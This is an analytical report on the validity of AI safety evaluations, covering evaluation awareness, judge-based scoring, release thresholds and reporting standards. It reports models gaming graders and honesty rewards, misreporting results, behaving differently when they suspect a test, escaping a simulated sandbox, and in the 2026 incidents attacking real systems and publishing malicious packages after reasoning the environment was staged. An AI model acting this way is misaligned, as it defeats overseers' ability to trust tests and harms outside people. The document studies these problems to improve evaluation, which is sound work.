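In November 2026, cheema criticised the system card for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in what direction or by how much. cheema also found its wording on prevalence confusing. The 43% figure does imply some effect, since a transcript can score 6 only if awareness is linked to a real choice. But a judge inferred that link from reading the transcript, and the choice could have been safer, more harmful or trivial. Anthropic asks its models to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. Whether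 they do is a question about r and n that an experiment can answer.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a small one. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious chance to cheat, and added one line at the start of the prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1 it went from 57% to 53%. If the invented chatbot reacted as strongly as Fable 5.2 and recognised every scenario, a test rate of 2% could mean nearly 10% in use.

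That ratio shouldn't be applied to other tests. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. Because such measurements are expensive, the experiment covered only one added line, the one that had seemed most revealing in earlier tests. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some runs without the line. And a sentence about measuring behaviour might remind the model to behave well, whatever it believes about its situation. Even so, the contrast between the two versions is large enough to justify repeating the experiment on more tasks, and a developer could publish the results in its system card.

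Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can use a better method, which *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes for several open-weight models. They first train a simple classifier to find the pattern of activity that goes with recognising a test. They then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model answers, and compare its behaviour. Microsoft's summary of the study, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports a significant effect on safety that differed between models. A careful version would also disturb the activity at random by the same amount, because any disturbance might change the answers.

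The direction of evaluation awareness's effect also varies. Hobbhahn reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts that Google DeepMind researchers later found no reliable improvement in Gemini's behaviour when it recognised that a scenario was artificial. The result depended "on what the model thinks the environment is for". Gemini acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise. In one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's intended solution.

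### Training that raises the score

Developers can also unintentionally weaken extrapolation by training on the test scenarios or on the scores of the judge that grades them. Training on the scenarios is a form of contamination, which a fresh set of scenarios can reveal. Training on the judge's scores is harder to notice. Suppose the judge catches half of the unsafe responses, so a measured rate of 2% corresponds to a true rate of 4%. The developer then uses the same judge to reward the chatbot during training. Because the judge passes almost any reply that contains a crisis line number, the chatbot learns to add one. The measured rate drops to 0.5%, while clinicians reading the replies would still call 4% unsafe. The judge now catches only one unsafe response in eight, so its earlier validation no longer applies.

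New scenarios would not reveal this, because the judge would pass those replies too. The developer needs clinicians, or a judge it has never used as a reward, to label the replies. If the rate falls only when the judge used as a reward does the labelling, the chatbot has learned to satisfy that judge.

In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, including on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task).

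Learning to exploit a score can also make a model behave worse outside the test. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In later simulations, it broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems, and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to that degree, which is fairly direct evidence that the training caused the change.

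Some scores rise without any relevant training. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic reported in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model could have found the information for a user.

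Fable 5.2 may score better on honeypots without behaving better elsewhere. On one set of them it cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Some of the remaining cheating was easy to miss because the numbers it reported differed slightly from the ones in its code. When peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, it exploited them. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. That impression rests on very little data, but a developer should compare the models outside the honeypots before reporting a threefold improvement.

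### The 2026 incidents

In the agent incidents of 2026, models attacked real systems that they took for part of a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

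Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the environment was staged, partly because the systems' date was 2026. A third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

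A false belief cannot explain all of this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the separate UK AISI incident. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young had warned that a model's answers about a situation may not predict its actions in it, and in these cases Mythos 5's answers did not. The simulations did reproduce what the model had done on the real internet, so they succeeded as tests.

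Earlier tests had given some warning. Anthropic traces the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it had described in earlier system cards. UK AISI had also seen a model, when given an accidentally unsolvable test, run code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. But nobody had forecast how often such tendencies would lead to attacks on strangers, and Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at "very low" until August.

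METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 agreed that the overall risk was very low. But METR doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because of evaluation awareness and because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. It suspected that more remained undetected. According to Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents, the January break-in that its first search overlooked involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR was right that some misbehaviour had gone undetected, although evaluation awareness wasn't what had hidden this case.

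Any forecast would have depended heavily on the setting. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. If the break-ins had occurred independently across runs, a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one. UK AISI, which gave its agents internet access on purpose, saw unsanctioned actions in 21% of its Mythos 5 runs. Its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), records 19 such actions in 122 attempts by all the agents on two challenges. The two organisations counted different things, since UK AISI included attempts that failed, but the gap is wide enough to make it risky to apply a rate from one setup to another.

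Most customers face less danger than the incidents suggest, because the models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour. But some partners use Mythos 5 without those safeguards, so the test conditions were much closer to their actual use.

Newer models did better when researchers tested them afterwards. XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause is improved training or awareness of the evaluation. The better results are equally consistent with both explanations, but only improved training would give customers a safer model.

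### Whether realistic tests can close the gap

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that UK AISI had given its agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. After the incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest tests, and it has since tightened internet access and added monitoring during tests. Precautions like these make tests less realistic. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run most cyber tests with no internet access and to state in every prompt what is out of bounds. Those rules protect people outside the test, but they also give the model another sign that it is being tested, and testers no longer see what it would do without the instruction.

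Sceptics expect models to get better at recognising tests faster than testers can make tests realistic. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence from evaluations, and that it gets harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models should be better at concealing it. A model that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless until release. On this view, a tester who removes every clue a human can see may still leave some that the model can use.

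The sceptics' argument applies mainly to results that show no bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has reasoned that the scenario isn't real. Mythos 5 wrongly reasoned this way about real people, so a model's belief that it was in a test is a poor excuse. A bad result can still mislead if the model took the scenario for a puzzle with one intended answer. Testers can check for this by rewriting the scenario to look less like a puzzle.

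How well a clean test result predicts behaviour in use depends heavily on whether ordinary use produces records of the situation being tested. People in distress talk to the invented chatbot 100,000 times a week, so its developer can replay those conversations and check its forecasts against what happened. Because real people wrote the messages, they give the model little sign that it is being tested. Testers have to construct opportunities for an agent to sabotage its developer's research, because no log contains a thousand genuine ones. When a model considers in 96% of these constructed runs that it may be under evaluation, and nobody has measured how that affects its behaviour, good conduct in those runs is weak evidence of how it would behave given a real opportunity.

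## Whether the score justifies the decision to release

Suppose the invented developer has dealt with every problem so far, and its chatbot really does respond unsafely in about 2% of its 100,000 weekly conversations with people in distress, or 2,000 a week. The developer still cannot determine from the estimate alone whether 2,000 is acceptable. To decide on release, it needs a limit, a reason for that limit, and a rule for what to do when the test results don't show whether the chatbot is within the limit.

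Developers often leave part of this unspecified. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who has authority to decide. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that their frameworks fell short. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers judge for themselves whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, depending on the deployment and "the broader risk landscape".

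### Choosing a pass mark

Professional examinations have the same difficulty, since no formula can determine how much a nurse must know. Many use the Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone just competent enough to practise. For each question, every panellist estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. A panellist's estimates add up to an expected score, and the average of those scores across the panel is the pass mark. If three panellists expect 68, 71 and 74 out of 100, the pass mark is 71. Panels often then check how many real candidates would fail, discuss their estimates and revise them.

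The result is still a value judgement, but outsiders can see who made it and how. Panellists may also estimate poorly. A National Academy of Education panel severely criticised the method in 1993 after reviewing its use in the US national school assessments, though other specialists defended it.

A panel for the chatbot could include clinicians, people who have been suicidal, and relatives. They would imagine a barely acceptable chatbot and estimate how often it would respond unsafely to each scenario. Nobody knows borderline chatbots the way experienced nurses know borderline nurses, so the panel would need a comparison, such as how often trained crisis-line volunteers respond unsafely to the same scenarios. The panel should also see how many unsafe conversations a week each possible limit would allow.

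Suppose the panel would accept an unsafe rate of 3.8% on 150 of the scenarios, but only 0.6% on the 50 in which the user is in immediate danger. These limits average 3% over all 200 scenarios. If the developer applied only that average, it would lose the stricter limit, which is the panel's most important judgement. All 20 unsafe responses in its test could have come from the 250 responses to those 50 scenarios. The chatbot would then pass with an unsafe rate of 2% overall, despite a rate of 8% where the panel would accept only 0.6%. The developer should therefore apply both limits.

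The limit is uncertain too. If ten panellists' overall limits had a standard deviation of one percentage point, their average would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. Another panel of ten could easily have chosen 2.5% or 3.5%.

### When the estimate passes and its upper end fails

The 95% interval around the developer's 2%, which accounts for repeated answers to the same scenarios, runs from about 0.5% to 3.5%. Under a 3% limit, the chatbot passes if the developer looks only at the point estimate, but fails if the upper end of the interval must be below the limit.

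The table shows roughly how often a test of this size would lead to release under each rule, for chatbots with different true rates.

| True unsafe rate | Released if the point estimate is below 3% | Released if the upper end is below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost always | 90% of the time |
| 2% | 90% | 30% |
| 3.5% | 30% | 3% |

The point-estimate rule lets through nearly a third of chatbots whose true rate is 3.5%, which is over the limit. The upper-end rule stops almost all of these, but it also holds back most chatbots whose true rate is 2%.

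To choose between the rules, the developer has to compare the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let H be the cost of releasing a chatbot that is over the limit, W the cost of withholding one that is within it, and q the probability that this chatbot is over. Releasing is the better choice when:

q × H < (1 − q) × W

If the developer has no other information, its test result makes q about 10%. The developer should then release only if wrongly releasing is less than nine times as bad as wrongly withholding. The point-estimate rule releases whenever q is below about 50%, which makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad. The upper-end rule requires q to be below about 2.5%, which makes sense if wrongly releasing is 39 times as bad.

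The harm from withholding the product depends on what people would use instead. If they would stay with an older chatbot that has a 4% unsafe rate, each week of delay would mean about 2,000 more unsafe conversations. If they would talk to a trained volunteer, the delay might do no harm. Unlike a death, a delay can be reversed, which favours a stricter rule for a product like this one.

Testing more would cost the developer less than either mistake. If the estimate stayed at 2%, using about 460 scenarios instead of 200 would bring the upper end below 3%. Having three doctors label the extra 1,300 responses would cost about $16,000 at the rate paid in the mental-health audit. But the developer must set the size of the larger test in advance and count all the results. If it used the point-estimate rule and ran three separate tests, a chatbot with a true rate of 3.5% would have about a two-in-three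 chance of passing at least once.

Developers can also release a model with restrictions. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in its cybersecurity filters and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. As in the decision to release a model, Anthropic was weighing the harm of allowing too much against the harm of blocking too much, but for individual requests.

### Safer than the previous model

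Many published safety claims compare a model with an older one instead of with a limit. For example, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training). As with the ImageNet rankings, such a comparison may be sound even if the absolute rates are not, and it can justify replacing an older model that would otherwise stay in use.

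A comparison with the previous model is not evidence that the new model is safe enough. A chatbot that cuts its unsafe rate from 4% to 2% but attracts twice as many users in distress produces as many unsafe conversations as before. Small increases in the rate also add up. If a company allows each version to be up to half a percentage point worse than the last, five releases can take the rate from 2% to 4.5%.

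Whether a new model looks safer also depends on which older model it is compared with. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audit, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. A reader could call it a step back from Opus 5 or a step forward from the other two.

OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) adds that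 the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported the actions it had taken.

This is clear evidence that alignment tests can stop a commercially important release. The new model's worse results were a sound reason to keep selling its predecessor, but they did not show that the predecessor was safe enough. To judge that, an outsider would need the threshold and both models' scores. The OpenAI and Anthropic decisions may both have been right, since the two declines could have differed greatly in size and seriousness.

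Companies also compare their models with their rivals' when they estimate marginal risk, the danger a model adds to a world that already contains other companies' models. Mowshowitz approves of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* for covering both marginal and absolute risk. Companies need to assess absolute risk too, because each could correctly conclude that its own model adds little even if the total risk is unacceptable.

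### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

For the most dangerous capabilities, developers usually set a threshold in words and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. When it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, the outcome can depend on the rule for handling uncertainty. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. This resembles the upper-end rule, since the company acted on what the model might be able to do. Developers can make such decisions long before release. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back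 certain larger runs for longer, until new safety and security requirements were in place.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it held this judgement "with some uncertainty". Under a rule like OpenAI's for cyber capabilities, that uncertainty might have been enough to treat the model as having reached CB-2.

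Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Some of its evidence suggested greater danger. In an exercise with rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But Anthropic also found that the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. It concluded that the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but poorly calibrated about novelty and which technical details mattered.

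Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but he calls marginal assessments like this one "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, nobody can tell how close the model came. MCNAIR reviewed the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1 and found that the decision depended mostly on the model's failure to give good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated guidance in exercises with people. Expert judgement is a reasonable basis for a threshold, and the Angoff method relies on it too, but examiners who use that method write down the pass mark before they decide who has passed.

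Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel weapons in the August *Risk Report*. A more detailed definition may well be better, but if a company revises a threshold while its models are approaching it, it should also report how those models would have fared under the old wording.

A developer can choose an option between full safeguards and none. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic took protective measures against novel weapons with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it judged that the models fell short of CB-2. The post proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks in developing a weapon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a split release in which everyone can use Fable 5.2, but organisations must apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

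A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between models and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but a company that discounts a bad result for them should also discount a good result from the same test. The company should say beforehand whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass, since the decision to release may depend on that rule.

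### Whether consequences belong to validity

A release rule can do harm even when the score is accurate. Suppose the 3% limit leads the developer to train its chatbot to give a crisis number and end the conversation as soon as a user mentions suicide. The unsafe rate falls, but some users feel rejected and stop looking for help.

Messick would have counted this as evidence about validity. The harm shows that the scoring guide treats abandoning a user as safe, so the test leaves out part of the construct. He wanted researchers to find out whether a bad outcome came from a fault in the test, and did not hold that every bad outcome makes a test invalid. On this view, the developer has to keep studying what happens to users after release, because some test faults become visible only when people act on the scores.

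The opposing view is that consequences matter but are a separate policy question. The education researcher W. James Popham argued this in 1997, and Cizek's objection to the 2014 definition is similar. If clinicians would call 2% of the responses unsafe, that figure is correct whether the company releases the chatbot, withdraws it or uses the score in a misleading advertisement. Separating the questions lets people who disagree about release agree on the measurement. It also protects evaluators from pressure to adjust a score to get the decision someone wants.

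The crisis-number example supports Messick on one point, because the consequence reveals a fault in the measurement. But suppose the chatbot responds well, and people in distress come to rely on it so much that they stop seeing friends. The estimate of unsafe responses could still be right, and the dispute would be about whether to offer the product. Kane's separate evaluation of each use fits both cases. Someone has to check the consequences, whatever the developer calls that work, and nobody will if evaluators leave it to the policy team and the policy team assumes that a validated score has settled the matter.

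### What companies do with unwelcome findings

A release rule also has to specify what happens when someone outside the company finds a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for public evidence that such findings change anything. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classes 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

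Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86.0%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a particular measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly linked it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

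The 86% would include any problem that a company fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator, so companies may have ignored a smaller share of the findings. Classifying the risks and responses also took judgement. But an outsider cannot tell a quiet fix from no fix, so in most of these cases the public cannot know whether the finding affected any decision.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection applies even if OpenAI decided well, because a company that sets the limit, runs the test and earns money from the release could have decided the other way on the same scores.

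The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. The invented developer could adopt some of these procedures voluntarily by promising, before the test, to answer every serious outside finding in writing within a fixed time and to let the evaluator retest the chatbot after any fix.

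## What reporting standards ask for and what laboratories publish

An outsider who doubts the invented developer's 2% figure needs to know which judge labelled the responses, how often that judge is wrong, and where the 200 scenarios came from. The developer's system card gives only the figure and a sentence about people in distress. Since 2025, researchers, governments and developers have published several lists of what an evaluation report should include. Most of these lists are voluntary, and several mainly cover what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave.

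### Requirements for each inference

The most detailed list is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: relevance to a threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation (how the testers got the model to do its best), the model's results, comparison scores such as those of human experts, and interpretation. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by describing a bad test fully and honestly.

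Government guidance is more general. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2. The draft offers voluntary, preliminary practices for choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In July, *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on that draft with advice for outside evaluators. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to a related series from the network, proposes that evaluators share at least the evaluation's purpose and method, the exact system tested, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest.

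Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) also recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. It acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on tests someone built. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million research grant programme, applies more directly to the invented chatbot.

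The table sorts the main requirements by the inference they support.

| Inference | STREAM | International Network | AAIMES Network (Canada) | Anthropic (wellbeing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Who the raters were, how they worked and how far they agreed; whether the developer compared an LLM judge with people or other judges | A check of the LLM judge against human labels on a representative sample | The raters' rubric or the judge's prompt and version; how far people checked automated scores | The judge's agreement with human experts |
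| Generalization | The number of items and runs, and a measure of uncertainty | Several runs of each item, with standard errors or intervals | A description of the dataset, and confidence intervals in almost all cases | At least 100 distinct items for complex conversations, or 1,000 for simpler tests |
| Extrapolation | The threat model, the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test | Test conditions close to real use; any evaluation awareness that the model puts into words | The contexts of use that the results cover | The same kind of product as in the claim; simulated users checked against real usage |
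| Decision | Results that would change the conclusion, and notable disagreements about it | Outside its scope | Conflicts of interest | Separate results for harmful answers and needless refusals, by severity |

A developer can easily meet the scoring requirements without showing that its judge is accurate. STREAM's checklist includes whether the developer compared its judge with people or other judges, and a comparison on 20 obvious cases would be enough to answer yes. Anthropic wants a figure for agreement, which is better, but Zhu proposes separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections, which would also show whether a judge passes nearly everything.

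The International Network also suggests prediction-powered inference, which combines many labels from a judge with a smaller number from people. People label a random part of the test, and the evaluator uses the difference between their labels and the judge's to correct the overall rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + average of (human label − judge's label) on the checked responses

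An unsafe label counts as 1 and a safe label as 0. Suppose clinicians check 300 of the invented developer's 1,000 responses, chosen at random, and label 9 unsafe. The judge flagged 6 of those 9 and no others in the sample. The correction is 3/300, or one percentage point, so the estimate rises from 2% to 3%. If the responses were independent, the corrected estimate's standard error would be about 0.7 points, compared with 1.0 for the clinicians' 300 labels alone. Because the checked responses come from the test itself, the developer doesn't have to assume that the judge makes the same errors as in an earlier validation.

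Anthropic is right to count distinct items, since repeated answers to one scenario add little evidence that a result generalizes. The invented developer has 1,000 responses but only 200 distinct scenarios, well below the suggested 1,000 for a simple test. The count doesn't show how the writers chose the scenarios, however. A thousand distinct scenarios in which users state their intentions openly would meet the guideline but include no guarded users.

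The AAIMES Network's Canadian post shows why a score needs an interval. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. If both models answered the same questions, a report should also give an interval for the difference. It should list the sources of variation that each interval covers, because two reports can both meet a requirement for intervals while their intervals measure different things. NIST tried one statistical approach, generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

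Evaluators often adjust a test while building it, for instance by rewording prompts until the model understands the task. According to the International Network, using the same items for these adjustments and the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and the rest for the reported result. With 200 scenarios, about 50 would remain. Finding no failures in 50 independent scenarios rules out only failure rates above about 6%, so a developer with so few scenarios should write more.

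The invented test falls outside both STREAM and the International Network's guidance. The network excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as well as tests of safeguards. Much of the advice still applies, but the advice on elicitation needs changing. Someone testing whether a model can help build a weapon should look for the prompts that bring out its best performance, because an attacker would do the same. But to estimate how a chatbot treats people in distress, an evaluator needs prompts like the ones those people write.

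OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations leaves a similar gap. OpenAI recommends that a report state the claim the test was designed to assess and the evidence that the result is valid, which is close to Kane's approach. It sorts most claims into three types: whether a model has a capability, how well safeguards hold, and how models compare under equal conditions. Claims about the rate of harm in ordinary use do not fit any of these types well.

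### Which rules are binding

None of these lists has legal force. The European Union and California have binding rules, but the rules differ in what they require and who receives the information.

The EU's AI Act binds developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing and following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the model did in the test and not a fault in the method, so it covers the scoring inference. External validity means that the result holds in real conditions, which is the extrapolation inference.

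A result can be reproducible without generalizing. Another team could rerun the invented developer's 200 scenarios with the same judge and get 2% again, even if 200 different scenarios would have given 5%. The Code's signatories send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outside researchers may never see the evidence.

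California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computing used in training, to publish a transparency report when they release a new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of that risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

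SB 53 does not specify judge error rates, confidence intervals or numbers of test items. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A chatbot that fails suicidal users one at a time would probably not meet that definition, however many people it harmed in total.

### What three developers disclosed in 2025

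*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three published reports with STREAM's criteria. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of the time. At most 23 criteria applied to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated raters.

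OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Together, the companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, 8 of them fully. No report met any of the other 7. For example, none included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion.

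The companies also left out different things, and each could have improved its report by including what another published. For a virology test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no expert scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no intervals.

The missing expert scores affected how dangerous Gemini looked. Google DeepMind had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and it did somewhat better than they did. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for six tests, Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

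The format of that test also hid a difference between two OpenAI models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio, the test's developer, later had them identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, but a reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving laboratory problems.

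Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan. Readers could still calculate from the number of questions that a score near 50% has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 17 points.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could apply its criteria differently. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any disagreements before finalizing them. Three reports from one spring are weak evidence of current practice, and the researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

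### Safety figures in late 2026

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports results from a test it built after the Hugging Face incident. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's sentence does not include the number of runs, so readers can't tell how far above 0% the true failure rate could be. With no failures in 25 independent runs, it could still be as high as 11%. With none in 1,000, the limit would be 0.3%. Much less data is needed to show that the two models differ. Even if each model had only 25 runs, a result of 12 failures against none would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

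The wording also doesn't make clear whether Astra ran without production safeguards, as Sol did. If Astra had them, the safeguards could account for some of the improvement. This is why STREAM requires a report to specify the safeguards active during a test. A reader would also need to know whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar tasks, since the company designed the test after a known incident.

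OpenAI also reports that Astra responds more safely than Sol to challenging requests, some from real users and some from people trying to provoke harmful answers (OpenAI groups the two sources together). Requests from real users are better evidence for extrapolation than invented ones. But because these requests were selected for difficulty, the results can be used to compare the models but not to estimate how often ordinary users receive an unsafe answer.

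Astra's system card has a dated change log, which makes errors easier to trace. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because the earlier evaluation was misconfigured. It also noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, someone comparing Astra with a later model could mistake a change in the test for a change in behaviour.

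Anthropic's September system card covers both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave Fable extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a score from one configuration may be a poor guide to the other. A reader has to check which one Anthropic tested.

The Mythos 5.2 card does not estimate how evaluation awareness changed behaviour, an omission that cheema criticised and that weakens the extrapolation inference. The card's comparison between models also depends on scoring, because a judge decided which audit transcripts linked awareness to a choice (43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5). Suppose, for illustration, that the judge gives a high score to 80% of transcripts in which awareness did affect a choice and to 30% of those in which it did not. The formula for correcting an unsafe rate would turn Mythos 5.2's 43% into 26% and Opus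 5.5's 36% into 12%. Mythos 5.2's true share would then be more than double Opus 5.5's, although its published share is only about a fifth higher. Measuring the judge's real error rates would be hard, because nobody knows for certain why a model made a choice. Researchers could start with models whose awareness they had deliberately altered.

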